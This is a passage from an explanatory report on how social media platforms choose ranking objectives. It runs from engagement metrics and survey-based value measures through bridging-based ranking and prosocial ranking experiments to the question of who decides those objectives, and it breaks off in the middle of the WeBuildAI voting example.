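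The choice of retention measure affects how serious this problem is. Cunningham and colleagues count monthly users, daily users and sessions as measures of retention. Habit plays little part in opening an app once a month, but it may be the main reason someone opens it 20 times a day. Platforms can also prompt visits with notifications. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, Facebook predicts both how likely someone is to want a notification and how likely they are to open the app after receiving it. Giving weight to the second prediction could raise the number of daily users without improving the feed.

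If a company sets the weight w on survey answers to maximize retention, those answers affect the feed only to the extent that they predict return visits. An opinion that has no effect on whether people come back would get no weight.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed a way to use behavioural data without treating behaviour as the goal. They borrowed the method from psychology and education, where researchers estimate qualities they cannot observe directly, for example using test answers to estimate mathematical ability. In the paper, the unobserved quantity is V, which equals 1 if a user values an item and 0 if not. The system ranks items by P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values the item given everything they did with it.

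The designer gives V a meaning by choosing an anchor, a behaviour whose connection to value they are willing to assume. The researchers applied the method to tweets that Twitter recommended through notifications, using three days of data on millions of users. Their anchor was pressing the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody does on something they value.

A simplified version shows how this helps. If people press the button only on items they don't value, and do so at a constant rate r, then for any behaviour b:

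share of items not valued, given b = (button rate among items with b) / r

Suppose users value half of their notifications, never press the button on those, and press it on 1% of all notifications. They then press it on 2% of the notifications they don't value, so r is 2%. If they press it on 0.2% of the notifications they reply to, which is a tenth of r, they don't value a tenth of those notifications. A reply therefore implies a 90% chance that the user values the notification.

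The rate r is not constant, because people often click on a tweet to see what it is before asking for fewer like it. If users press the button after 1.4% of clicks and r is 2%, the formula implies that they don't value 70% of what they click on. But if people who have clicked on something they don't value press the button 4% of the time, the share is only 35%. The researchers had this problem with the real data. Before they included the link between clicking and the button in their model, they estimated only a 32% chance that a click indicated value, below the 50% they had assumed for notifications in general. With the link included, the estimate rose to 65%, compared with 77% for watching a video and 93% for a reply.

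The method replaces a long list of hand-picked weights with a few explicit assumptions that others can dispute. Some are strong, such as the assumption that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random. The researchers also chose the anchor, and a different one would change what V means. They considered using the "favorite" button as the anchor but pointed out that people also press it to save a tweet or end a conversation.

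The paper does not report the effect on engagement, because its authors argued that engagement cannot show whether a measure of something else is correct. They checked whether the model put the behaviours in a sensible order. This is fairly weak evidence, since they had revised the model after an earlier version produced an implausible order. They suggested stronger tests, such as whether the estimates predict users' survey answers and whether more people complain or leave once the platform ranks by the estimates, but reported no results from them.

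### Holdout groups that last a year

In *Better Feeds*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute report, a working group of academics and former industry staff turned similar ideas into a policy proposal (Moehring, Cooper et al., 2025). The report argues that platforms should aim for long-term user value, meaning outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". Each company could develop its own measure, but it would have to be based on what users, or at least a representative sample of them, have said. High engagement would not be sufficient evidence of long-term value.

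The report sorts signals by how deliberate, effortful, explicit and clear they are. Scrolling past a post scores low on all of these, and changing a setting or completing a survey scores high. The categories in the report are only a guide, because someone may put effort into a long comment but write it in an impulsive rage.

Its most distinctive proposal is that companies judge their own changes using holdout groups, which are sets of users who don't receive changes that everyone else gets. Many platforms already have such groups but rarely publish the results. Under the proposal, a platform would start a new group each year, freeze that group's version of the product for at least 12 months, and compare the group with other users. It would report how many people in each group were still active after one, six and 12 months, what they said in surveys, and how they fared on measures of harm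 or benefit. Changes meant only to prevent direct and immediate harm, such as suicidal thoughts, could still go to everyone.

The comparison needs both retention data and surveys. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and a change drives away 100 of the dissatisfied ones. Satisfaction among those who remain rises from 60% to 67%, although no one has become more satisfied. The retention data would show the departures.

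Moehring and colleagues also want independent auditors, because a company could let the holdout group's version of the product get worse. If it stopped retraining the models that serve that group, the current version would look better by comparison. The auditors would need to examine both versions and check that the two groups were alike.

Year-long holdouts would catch slow losses of the kind Facebook and YouTube found, but would not show which of a year's hundreds of changes had caused a loss. They also would not test the engagement objective itself if both groups had it from the beginning. Like shorter A/B tests, they would miss most of the harm from creators who adapt to the new ranking. The report lets platforms define some of the metrics, so a company could choose those it expects to do well on. The report therefore recommends that public authorities run their own surveys of users across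 platforms.

### Musk's "unregretted user-seconds"

Elon Musk has said that X's goal is "to maximize unregretted user-seconds", which sounds close to long-term user value. He had earlier given the example of someone who says they spent two hours on TikTok and regrets it, according to VideoAge International. When he stated the goal, in a post announcing a change to the ranking, he added that too much negativity on the site increased user time but not unregretted time, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk announces major change to his X app*. Kleinberg and colleagues draw the same distinction between time and benefit.

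The figures Musk has published don't measure regret. In January 2024 he posted a graph showing a seven-day average of 360.7 billion user-seconds, about 100 million hours, according to Robison (2024), but that total includes any time people regretted. He also polled users on whether their feed had improved over six months. Gizmodo reported that 49.5% thought it was better and 38.2% worse, but its figures for the three answers add up to more than 100%, and the people who vote in Musk's polls are not a random sample of X's users. None of the main weights reported from X's August 2026 code applies to a prediction of regret, and X does not appear to have published a measurement of it.

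The company could estimate regretted time by asking a random sample of people after each session how much of it they regretted, then training a model on the answers. Even then, the goal as Musk words it has a flaw, because it ignores regretted minutes instead of subtracting them. Suppose one feed holds a user for 30 minutes and they regret none of it, while another holds them for 60 minutes and they regret 24. The second feed wins with 36 unregretted minutes. If the company subtracted the regretted minutes from the unregretted ones, the first feed would win by 30 to 12.

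External surveys provide a rough check on the claim. Moehring and colleagues cite a 2024 Harris Poll in which almost half of Generation Z users reportedly regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted that of YouTube or Netflix. However, wishing an app did not exist is different from regretting the time spent on it, since people may object to what the app does to others. In June 2026, after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained in a post that X had become more aggressive, Musk replied that the algorithm needed "a complete overhaul", according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026).

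### Buttons, topics and written instructions

Users can also state preferences without waiting for a survey, through settings and buttons such as "not interested". Moehring and colleagues consider these the most reliable evidence of long-term value where a platform has them. But at the workshop, most platforms said that only a few percent of their users used such controls, apart from following accounts.

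People may leave feed controls unused even if they aren't content with the feed. A 2021 Meta document, made public in a lawsuit, compared two versions of a setting that hides like counts. When users had to turn the setting on, 0.72% did so, while 35% kept it on when it was the default. Whether people keep a default is therefore weak evidence of what most would choose. One platform at the workshop raised participation as much as tenfold with methods such as prompting people or putting the control on every post.

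The buttons also often disappoint users. Moehring and colleagues conclude from several studies that controls frequently have little or no effect on the user's feed. In an extreme example, Fortune (2024) reported that the number of Musk's posts shown to a test account on X more than doubled after the tester selected "not interested in Elon Musk". One account cannot show what the button usually does, or that pressing it caused the increase.

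These button presses can be useful to a platform in aggregate. In a 2022 analysis, Facebook used clicks on the small X in the corner of posts to train a model that predicted dislike. When it added the prediction to the ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and the prevalence of viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. Pressing such a button can therefore improve other people's feeds, even if the person who pressed it notices little change in their own.

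Topic settings let people exclude a whole subject, such as diet videos, but they work only if the platform labels items correctly. For example, advertisers on Facebook specify no topic for over 20% of advertisements, so a user who has blocked a topic can still see advertisements about it. People also differ in whether they want to judge individual posts or make one decision about a subject and never open the settings again.

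Written instructions could let users state what they want without choosing from a fixed list of topics. In late 2025 Instagram began letting users see and edit the topics it had inferred for their Reels, Threads tested letting users post requests to its algorithm, and YouTube tested a home feed that people could adjust with a typed prompt. Roboin's report includes a screenshot of a prototype X timeline that also takes prompts. A platform can learn more from a request for fewer arguments and more local news than from many clicks, and language models can now interpret such requests. Participants in the 2024 workshop foresaw that people who rarely press a button might not write a sentence either, and that the software would need to know enough about each post to apply the instruction. The platform must also decide how much weight to give the instruction against predicted engagement, as it does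 with survey responses.

### When users coordinate their ratings

Some people use ratings to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users in which 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Readers on TikTok, for instance, have organised to promote books by marginalised authors.

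The researchers modelled collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's tastes from those of people with similar records. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, so the system fills them in using the strongest patterns in the table and discards weaker ones. Suppose 90 people like one set of ten popular books and 10 people like another set of ten niche books. If every rating is 1, the strength of each pattern is the square root of the number of users times the number of books, which is 30 for the majority and 10 for the minority. A system that keeps only patterns stronger than 15 will recommend the popular books to everyone, including the 10 people who don't want them.

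If enough of the majority also rate a niche book highly, the minority's pattern can rise above the threshold, and minority readers start to get books they like. But if participants exaggerate too much, the system will mistake them for niche readers and give them worse recommendations. Fedorova and colleagues prove that under certain conditions some users gain and none lose. The platform can gain too, because its recommendations become more accurate and the campaign adds engagement.

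They tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where people record and review books. They trained a language model to recommend books and then altered the records. Recommendations improved significantly for the niche readers they targeted, and overall accuracy fell very little. But their simulated campaign included 80% of the users who mainly read the most popular books, far more than a real campaign is likely to recruit.

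Such campaigns depend on people giving ratings that don't match their own tastes. Groups can use the same method to bury a book or an opponent's posts. A 2019 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that some Twitter users reported posts to help themselves or a cause. Platforms respond by limiting how much any one person's reports count, or by giving users trust scores. These defences can weaken a well-meant campaign, because the ratings look much the same whether people coordinate to promote a neglected author or to silence one.

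## Ranking for wellbeing, civility and common ground

Surveys, buttons and written instructions let people say what they want from their own feeds. Other proposed objectives concern results that no single user can ask for, such as a town whose residents get along. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, gave two reasons why user controls cannot secure such results. Most people leave settings at their defaults, so someone still has to choose good defaults. And choices that suit each person can together harm the community, including people who never use the service.

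Jonathan Stray, then working for the Partnership on AI, proposed that companies adopt established measures of wellbeing, both as goals for their managers and as objectives for their algorithms. The Partnership is a nonprofit whose funding members include Facebook and Google, according to a disclosure on its *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*.

### Where a wellbeing measure could enter the system

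Researchers usually measure wellbeing by asking people about it. One standard question is how satisfied they are with life as a whole these days, on a scale from 0 to 10. Measures for whole communities add objective figures such as voter turnout or air pollution.

A platform could use such a measure as a term in the value model by predicting how much each post will contribute to a user's wellbeing and adding that to the post's score. It could instead put the measure in the launch rule and reject changes that make the test group worse off. Or it could survey users once or twice a year and revise the product if the results are poor. The last two options also cover changes that don't involve the formula. As Stray pointed out, a manager judged on wellbeing might replace the ranked feed with a chronological one.

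A life-satisfaction survey is much better suited to deciding whether to launch a ranking change, or to a yearly check, than to use in a value model. A click follows one post within seconds, whereas an answer about life satisfaction reflects everything that has happened to a person over several weeks. Someone who sees 300 posts a day will see 9,000 between two monthly surveys, and may also change jobs or fall ill. Suppose a ranking change replaces 900 of those posts and raises life satisfaction by 0.02 standard deviations. A company would need about 39,000 answers in each group of an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, which a large platform could manage. But if all 900 replacements helped equally, detecting the effect of a single one would take about 32 billion people in each group, so the survey can't be used to train a model to recognise which posts helped.

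Even the launch test would have to be long. Users can take three to six months to adapt fully to a change, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a review by academics and staff from companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. The review calls long-term wellbeing a major open problem for recommender systems.

Platforms have therefore ranked by quicker measures, expecting this to improve wellbeing, as Facebook did with MSI. Facebook told investors that related changes to its video recommendations had cut time on the service by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. Stray found no public evaluation of whether anyone felt better as a result. He wrote that Facebook could have surveyed general life satisfaction but would have struggled to separate its own effect from everything else in people's lives. He mentioned an engineering standard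 that recommends comparing users with non-users before and after a change, but knew of no published example.

The 2022 review by Stray and colleagues describes a more modest use of such measures as guardrails, which limit how far any later change may reduce a protected metric. A guardrail on average wellbeing could still miss serious harm to a few people. For example, a diet video may be harmless to most viewers, but an endless stream of them could hurt someone with an eating disorder. The review cites a training method by Singh and colleagues that penalizes a recommender according to how much unhealthy content its most exposed users see, rather than how much the average user sees.

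Some writers doubt that wellbeing should be an objective. *Positive AI* (2023) leaves open whether existing measures of wellbeing are adequate and what would happen if software optimized for them. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which concerns AI systems in general, warns against treating wellbeing as one quantity to maximize, because people should decide for themselves what a good life is. A guardrail partly meets this objection because it restrains the company without telling users how to live, but it cannot replace an objective. The 2022 review notes that a news recommender that excludes false stories still needs a rule for choosing among the true ones.

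### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved by people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, the system through which X adds user-written corrections and context to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. Wojcik and colleagues described the scoring method in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title. It starts by predicting each rating:

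predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here u is the rater and n is the note. The baseline shared by all ratings is μ, and iᵤ reflects how generous the rater tends to be. The rater's viewpoint is fᵤ and the note's slant is fₙ, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, iₙ, is the part of the note's approval that neither generous raters nor shared viewpoints explain. The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty that keeps them small. It infers viewpoints from the ratings, not from a list of left-wing and right-wing users, so people who rate notes alike end up with similar values of fᵤ.

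X ranks notes by iₙ, and in the basic published version a note needs about 0.4 to appear. The table uses invented ratings from 100 people for each note. It assumes that every rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1 and average generosity (iᵤ = 0), sets μ at 0.2 and leaves out the penalty.

| | Raters with viewpoint +1 | Raters with viewpoint −1 | Plain average | fₙ | iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 people, average 1.0 | 10 people, average 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
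| Note B | 50 people, average 0.9 | 50 people, average 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Note A has the higher plain average because most of its raters share its slant. The model predicts a rating of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 from raters who share that slant and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 from those on the other side, so A's iₙ is only 0.3. X would show note B and hold back note A. Another thousand supporters from the same side would not change this, so it is hard for one side to control which notes are shown.

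But a note appears only after enough people on both sides have rated it. In *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2024), Chuai and colleagues found no evidence that the feature had significantly reduced engagement with misleading posts. They suggested that most of a post's spread may happen before a note appears. Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that reposts fell by almost half once a note appeared, but by much less over the whole life of a post.

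Coverage is also patchy. In October 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had proposed accurate notes. On 74% of them, X was not showing the note to all users. The formula causes some of these gaps, because a correct note on a subject that divides the two sides may never reach the threshold. A note that repeats a mistake both sides share could also pass easily.

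Community Notes ranks notes, not posts. To rank a feed the same way, a platform would need ratings from both sides within minutes after each post appears, and most posts would never get them. The platform could instead predict how each side would rate a post.

### Scoring posts with a language model

A language model can score a post as soon as it appears, using only the text. Designers describe a quality such as compassion or hostility, the model rates how strongly the post shows it, and the platform moves the post up or down. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) described the older method, in which a company defined a concept such as clickbait, paid people to label examples and trained a separate classifier on them. This took months or even years for each concept. A language model can work from a written description, so designers can now add almost any value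 they can put into words.

Piccardi and colleagues applied this method to hostile political posts in the ten-day experiment on X mentioned earlier, published in *Science* in 2025 after a 2024 preprint. They used a list of eight attitudes that an earlier study had treated as threats to democracy, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence, social distrust and opposition to bipartisanship. A language model counted how many of the eight each political post expressed, and the researchers classed posts with at least four as hostile. These made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start.

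The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. They installed a browser extension that reordered posts as X loaded. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants in one experiment, and added more hostile posts for some participants in the other. The table compares these groups with their controls, using the preprint's figures.

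| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Share of posts liked, control and treated | 4.96% and 4.15% | 4.48% and 5.46% |

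The changes in warmth are barely statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the group that saw fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The changes in anger and sadness no longer showed up in the survey after the experiment, and the researchers did not test how long the change in warmth lasted.

None of the differences in likes, reposts, visits or time spent was statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that demoting hostile posts would probably do little harm to a platform's engagement. In an exploratory analysis, they also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. But the group that saw fewer hostile posts liked 16% fewer of the posts it saw than its control group did, and the sample was too small to show whether this was a real fall or chance. A company that looks for gains of 0.2% would want a much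 larger test.

The list of eight attitudes raises the question of who defines hostility. A citizen can oppose bipartisanship for good reasons, for instance because she thinks both parties have agreed on a bad policy. Requiring four attitudes protects a post that expresses only this one, but somebody chose that threshold as well as the list. In a 2021 paper, Stray and colleagues warned that current practice favours system designers' moral views and the problems that affect their social circles.

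Another objection is that such a ranking manipulates people. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. That is good for an experiment, because people who guess its purpose may adjust their answers. These participants had at least agreed to take part in a study, but a company that used the ranking in an ordinary product would be changing how users felt about their political opponents without their knowledge.

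Supporters reply that engagement ranking also reflects values. A company that ranks by predicted replies has decided that replies are worth having, and that decision affects readers whether or not anyone intended the effects. In the second experiment, seeing more hostile posts cooled people's feelings about as much as seeing fewer had warmed them, which supports this argument. The 2022 review by Stray and colleagues describes manipulation as an unwanted change in attitudes or behaviour, even if unintentional, and engagement ranking could meet that description.

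The reply shows that keeping the present ranking isn't neutral, but that doesn't make every alternative legitimate. A company that learns to make users feel warmer towards the opposing political party could use the same method to make them feel warmer towards a candidate or the company itself. If the company disclosed its aim and let users turn the ranking off, they could at least object.

### Six months on three platforms

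Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used a browser extension to change what American adults saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. Their sample consisted of 9,386 people who had kept the extension for at least a week. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which had won a peer-reviewed competition. Their polarization index combines how warmly people feel towards each party with how comfortable they would be having friends from the other party.

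| Ranker | What it changed | Effect on polarization index (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of the two parties | Lower, not significant |
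| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Added news on relevant topics from 95 credible and politically varied outlets | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

On average, the rankers narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points out of 100. Participants became warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. Their general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence.

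The rankers reduced active use of Facebook by 22 seconds a day and of Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased use of X by 19 seconds. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms haven't necessarily found the best available trade-off between business and social goals. The result for X fits this, though the extension could measure only time on a desktop computer, and X may rank for something else. Facebook could easily detect a loss of 22 seconds in its own A/B test, and under a strict launch rule it would reject the change.

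Diverse Approval was the closest to the idea behind Community Notes, but it used a language model's predictions instead of real ratings from both sides. It had no significant effect on polarization and was the only ranker that reduced time on X. This is some evidence against substituting predicted approval for real approval, but a single experiment cannot show whether the problem was the idea or the predictions.

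Overall, users of the five rankers reported slightly worse recent experiences on the platforms than users of the usual ranking, scoring 0.038 standard deviations lower on a four-question index. Most of the difference came from Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Both showed users posts from accounts they didn't follow, which may have displaced posts they valued. Add News was also one of the two rankers that clearly reduced polarization, so adopting it would benefit society but make users' experience slightly worse.

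Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, by contrast, caused no significant fall in reported experience. But it explicitly demotes moral outrage, which can be justified. A woman's furious account of police beating her brother could lose reach, while a calm defence of the police would not. Facebook's staff had the same worry about giving the angry reaction no weight. The 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues also notes that models of "toxicity" have misclassified language in ways biased by race and gender. Stray had warned a year earlier that a fall in measured polarization might only mean that a platform had silenced minority voices.

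The challenge's researchers reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it. But they report outcomes for the people reading the feed. To answer the objection, a platform would also have to check whose posts lost reach, and whether posts protesting real abuses lost more than others.

The size of the effect is also debatable. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so a reduction of 1.5 points reverses two and a half years of that increase. A review of other methods for reducing partisan hostility found an average effect of 5.4 points, over three times as large. But most of those methods were single encounters that few people would go through, and their effects may fade. A platform can change its ranking for everyone and leave the change in place. Stray and colleagues expect full adoption to have a larger effect than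 their experiment, because they could not alter feeds on phones, where most use takes place, and because politicians and journalists might post more constructively if the ranking rewarded it.

These expectations are reasonable, but the experiment did not test them. Creators could also learn to write posts that a language model rates as compassionate but that still attack the same people, much as marketers learned to seek copied links. Even a lasting reduction might matter little, because some political scientists find little evidence that disliking the other party makes people support violence or undemocratic behaviour. The experiment also found no change in support for violence.

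The statistical support for the combined effect on polarization is moderate. The effect passed the usual 5% threshold, but polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and testing many outcomes makes a chance result more likely. But all five rankers had effects in the same direction, and the result is close to that of Piccardi and colleagues. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that those who dropped out were different. Google's Jigsaw unit, which built the classifiers behind the two Uprank Bridging rankers, partly funded the tests of those two.

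Both experiments took place in the United States around an election, and their results may not apply elsewhere. Leaving Facebook reduced polarization among Americans in the 2018 experiment mentioned earlier. But the 2022 review describes a study in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which leaving social media for two weeks increased ethnic hostility, apparently because people with few offline contacts from other ethnic groups had been meeting members of those groups online.

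### Letting users choose the values

A platform could avoid imposing its own definition of civility by letting each user choose what to rank for. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reports that Kolluri and colleagues built such a system. Language models rate posts on 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness, and people can reorder their feeds by these values in real time. Users therefore set the weights in the value model, while the platform supplies the ratings.

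This largely answers the charge of manipulation, because users know about the ranking and have asked for it. It does less to promote common ground, because most people would probably keep the default weights, and those who changed them might not choose civility towards their opponents, as the timeline that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences suggests. The company also still decides what counts as wisdom when the model rates a post.

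Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that neither behaviour nor a list of words represents values well. They trace how a person's wish for meaningful connection is measured as engagement in the recommender, as daily active users in the company's reports and as quarterly revenue in the market. Preferences inferred from behaviour mix this wish with impulse, social pressure and addiction. When values are written as plain text, the software has to infer what they mean, and political slogans can be included as if they were values.

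"Full-Stack Alignment" proposes "thick models of value", which would have enough structure to distinguish lasting values from passing wants and to record why someone holds a value. In a feed, for example, such a model might define connection by what people look for in a friendship, such as being able to admit a problem and get an answer from someone who knows them. Fifty comments from strangers in an argument would then add nothing to a post's score, although they could add hundreds of points under Facebook's MSI metric. The model could also represent norms that a group shares, which separate lists of each person's preferences cannot.

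Edelman and colleagues compare this structure to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but doesn't determine what anyone says. They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. People would also have to write the grammar of values, and their decisions would matter most in disputed cases, such as whether anger at another group is one of a person's values or only a passing reaction. Engagement ranking doesn't require that distinction, because it counts an angry reply the same way in either case.

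## Who chose the objective and who was asked

Somebody has to choose the objective a platform ranks by, whether that is time spent, survey answers or compassion, and decide how much of one thing to give up for another. At YouTube and Facebook, executives and their staff made these decisions, and most of the people affected were involved only through the data collected about them.

### From being measured to having a veto

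In an A/B test, the company measures the behavior of people who usually don't know about the test and can't explain what their clicks meant. A survey lets them give an opinion, but only on the questions the company asks. An adviser can raise a subject nobody asked about, but the company may ignore the advice. A vote counts toward the decision under a rule set beforehand, and a veto lets its holder block a decision everyone else supports.

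Companies may call any of these participation. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that projects under that name vary widely and share no set of principles. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), Aviv Ovadya, who studies how the public could govern technology, and his colleagues proposed a stricter test that grades a process by how much power the company gives up. At level 0 the company decides alone, and at level 1 the public's views inform its decision. At level 2 it has committed in advance to a procedure for accepting or rejecting the result. At level 3 it has promised to adopt the result, and at level 4 outsiders regularly make binding decisions.

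The table lists the strongest role in choosing a ranking objective for which there is public evidence.

| Group | Strongest known role | Example | No public evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Decision and veto | Adopting watch time at YouTube and MSI at Facebook | Any outside body able to overrule them |
| Engineers and data scientists | Proposing objectives, setting weights | Goodrow's email of 2011 | A veto |
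| Users | Measured and surveyed | Surveys of 69,000 people for MSI | A vote on an objective |
| Outside academics | Advice | Research that Facebook said it did with university experts before adopting MSI | A say over the points |
| Creators | Measured, then informed | YouTube's blog post on watch time | Consultation before the 2012 change |
| Advertisers | Bargaining power | X's separation of advertisements from unsuitable posts | A formal say over the objective |
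| Youth councils | Advice | The council of teenagers TikTok set up in 2023 | Advice on the objective |
| Non-users | None | None | Any role |

The gaps in the last column don't prove that the companies asked nobody, because platforms publish little about such decisions. Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's decisions comes from a leak.

Even when users gave their views, the company decided how to use them, as Facebook did with its survey answers about reshares. In 2016 more than a thousand people rated their feeds for Facebook every day, according to the company, but Facebook chose what to maximize in response.

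### Advice on filters and on repeated videos

The best-documented case of a platform overruling its advisers concerns Instagram's beauty filters rather than its ranking. These filters alter a face in a photograph, and some imitate cosmetic surgery. Education Week (2026) reported that at the Los Angeles trial in February 2026, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, said all 18 outside experts Meta had consulted about the filters had raised concerns. *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* (Hinchliffe, 2026) describes the consultation as a panel that Meta convened, while Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg grilled in ‘Big Tobacco’ social media trial in Los Angeles* refers to a University of Chicago study. Both say the experts warned of harm to teenage girls. Zuckerberg testified that he had seen the feedback and discussed it.

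Meta had briefly disabled the filters, but Zuckerberg concluded that removing them would be "paternalistic". The company stopped making or recommending the filters itself but let people keep using those made by others. An employee with two teenage daughters emailed him to say that she supported his decision but didn't think it was right, according to Duffy and colleagues. In August 2026, a former executive who had overseen responsible innovation at Meta told a Tennessee jury that Zuckerberg had shut out her concerns about the filters (Salvatore, 2026, *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*). She also said that Meta's employees generally meant well on safety. In its lawsuit against Meta, Massachusetts calls the decision a veto, according to The Hill.

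Zuckerberg argued that there was too little evidence of harm and that he set a "high bar" for limiting expression. The experts could judge what filters might do to girls' self-image, but how much risk justifies restricting what people do with their own photographs is a question of values. Neither expertise in body image nor running the company gives someone special authority to answer it. Teenagers and parents had no vote, and since Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's voting shares, the other shareholders could not overrule him.

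YouTube has accepted advice that affected its recommendations. In November 2023 it announced that its advisory committee on youth and families had identified kinds of videos that are harmless when watched once but could hurt some teenagers when watched repeatedly, such as those comparing people's physical features. YouTube then limited repeated recommendations of these videos to teenagers. The limit changed the ranking but not the objective, and it probably reduced watch time only slightly because it applied to a few kinds of video for one age group.

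### Meta's Oversight Board and Community Forums

Meta's Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that began work in 2020, can order the company to restore or remove a post. *Democratic AI is Possible* puts these rulings at level 4, but it puts the board's opinions on wider policy at only level 1 because they don't bind Meta. The board was not designed to represent the public.

In its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's suspension, the Oversight Board said it had asked Facebook how News Feed affected the visibility of his posts, and that Facebook had declined to answer. The board recommended that the company review how its design choices might have contributed to the events of 6 January. None of the board's published decisions appears to have given it a say over what the feed maximizes.

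Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) introduced the forums as "a new method for making decisions", which seemed to offer the public more say. Meta later described them more modestly, saying that the findings "inform product and policy decisions", which is level 1.

The forums use deliberative polling, in which researchers survey participants, let them discuss the subject, and survey them again. According to Democracy Technologies, groups of 8 to 12 people in the forum on chatbots talked online and then questioned six experts, in sessions of about three hours on each of two days. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the process and publishes the results, so Meta can't hide results it dislikes.

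Meta chose the topics, though. In the first forum, more than 6,300 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in the metaverse, Meta's name for shared virtual spaces, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab*. In a second forum in October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how AI chatbots should treat users. A year later, a third forum asked how AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, should offer "proactive, personalized experiences". That topic is close to recommendation, but none of the three forums was about the objective of Facebook's or Instagram's feed.

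The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that ran forums for Meta, concluded that such forums are feasible and produce concrete recommendations. BIT has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It also mentions earlier deliberative processes, some of which may have touched on ranking.

### A food charity lets its stakeholders write the formula

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and caterers to shelters, food pantries and other organisations. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to rank possible recipients, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against the distance volunteers would drive. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe the year they spent letting the people involved decide on that balance.

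Three staff members took part, along with volunteers and people from recipient and donor organisations. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. From the answers, software built a personal value model, which estimated how much weight that person gave to eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the time since the last donation. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. Of the 15 who finished every session, ten preferred the learned model and five preferred their own rule.

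For each donation, all 23 models rank the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. If there are m options, the one in position k on a model's list gets m − k points per vote. Participants also decided how to divide the votes, giving an average of 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

The table shows an invented case in which everyone within a group agrees.

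| Group and votes | Order of preference | Nearby pantry | Church kitchen | Distant shelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 46 | Pantry, kitchen, shelter | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipients, 24 | Shelter, kitchen, pantry | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers, 19 | Kitchen, shelter, pantry | 0 | 38 | 19 |
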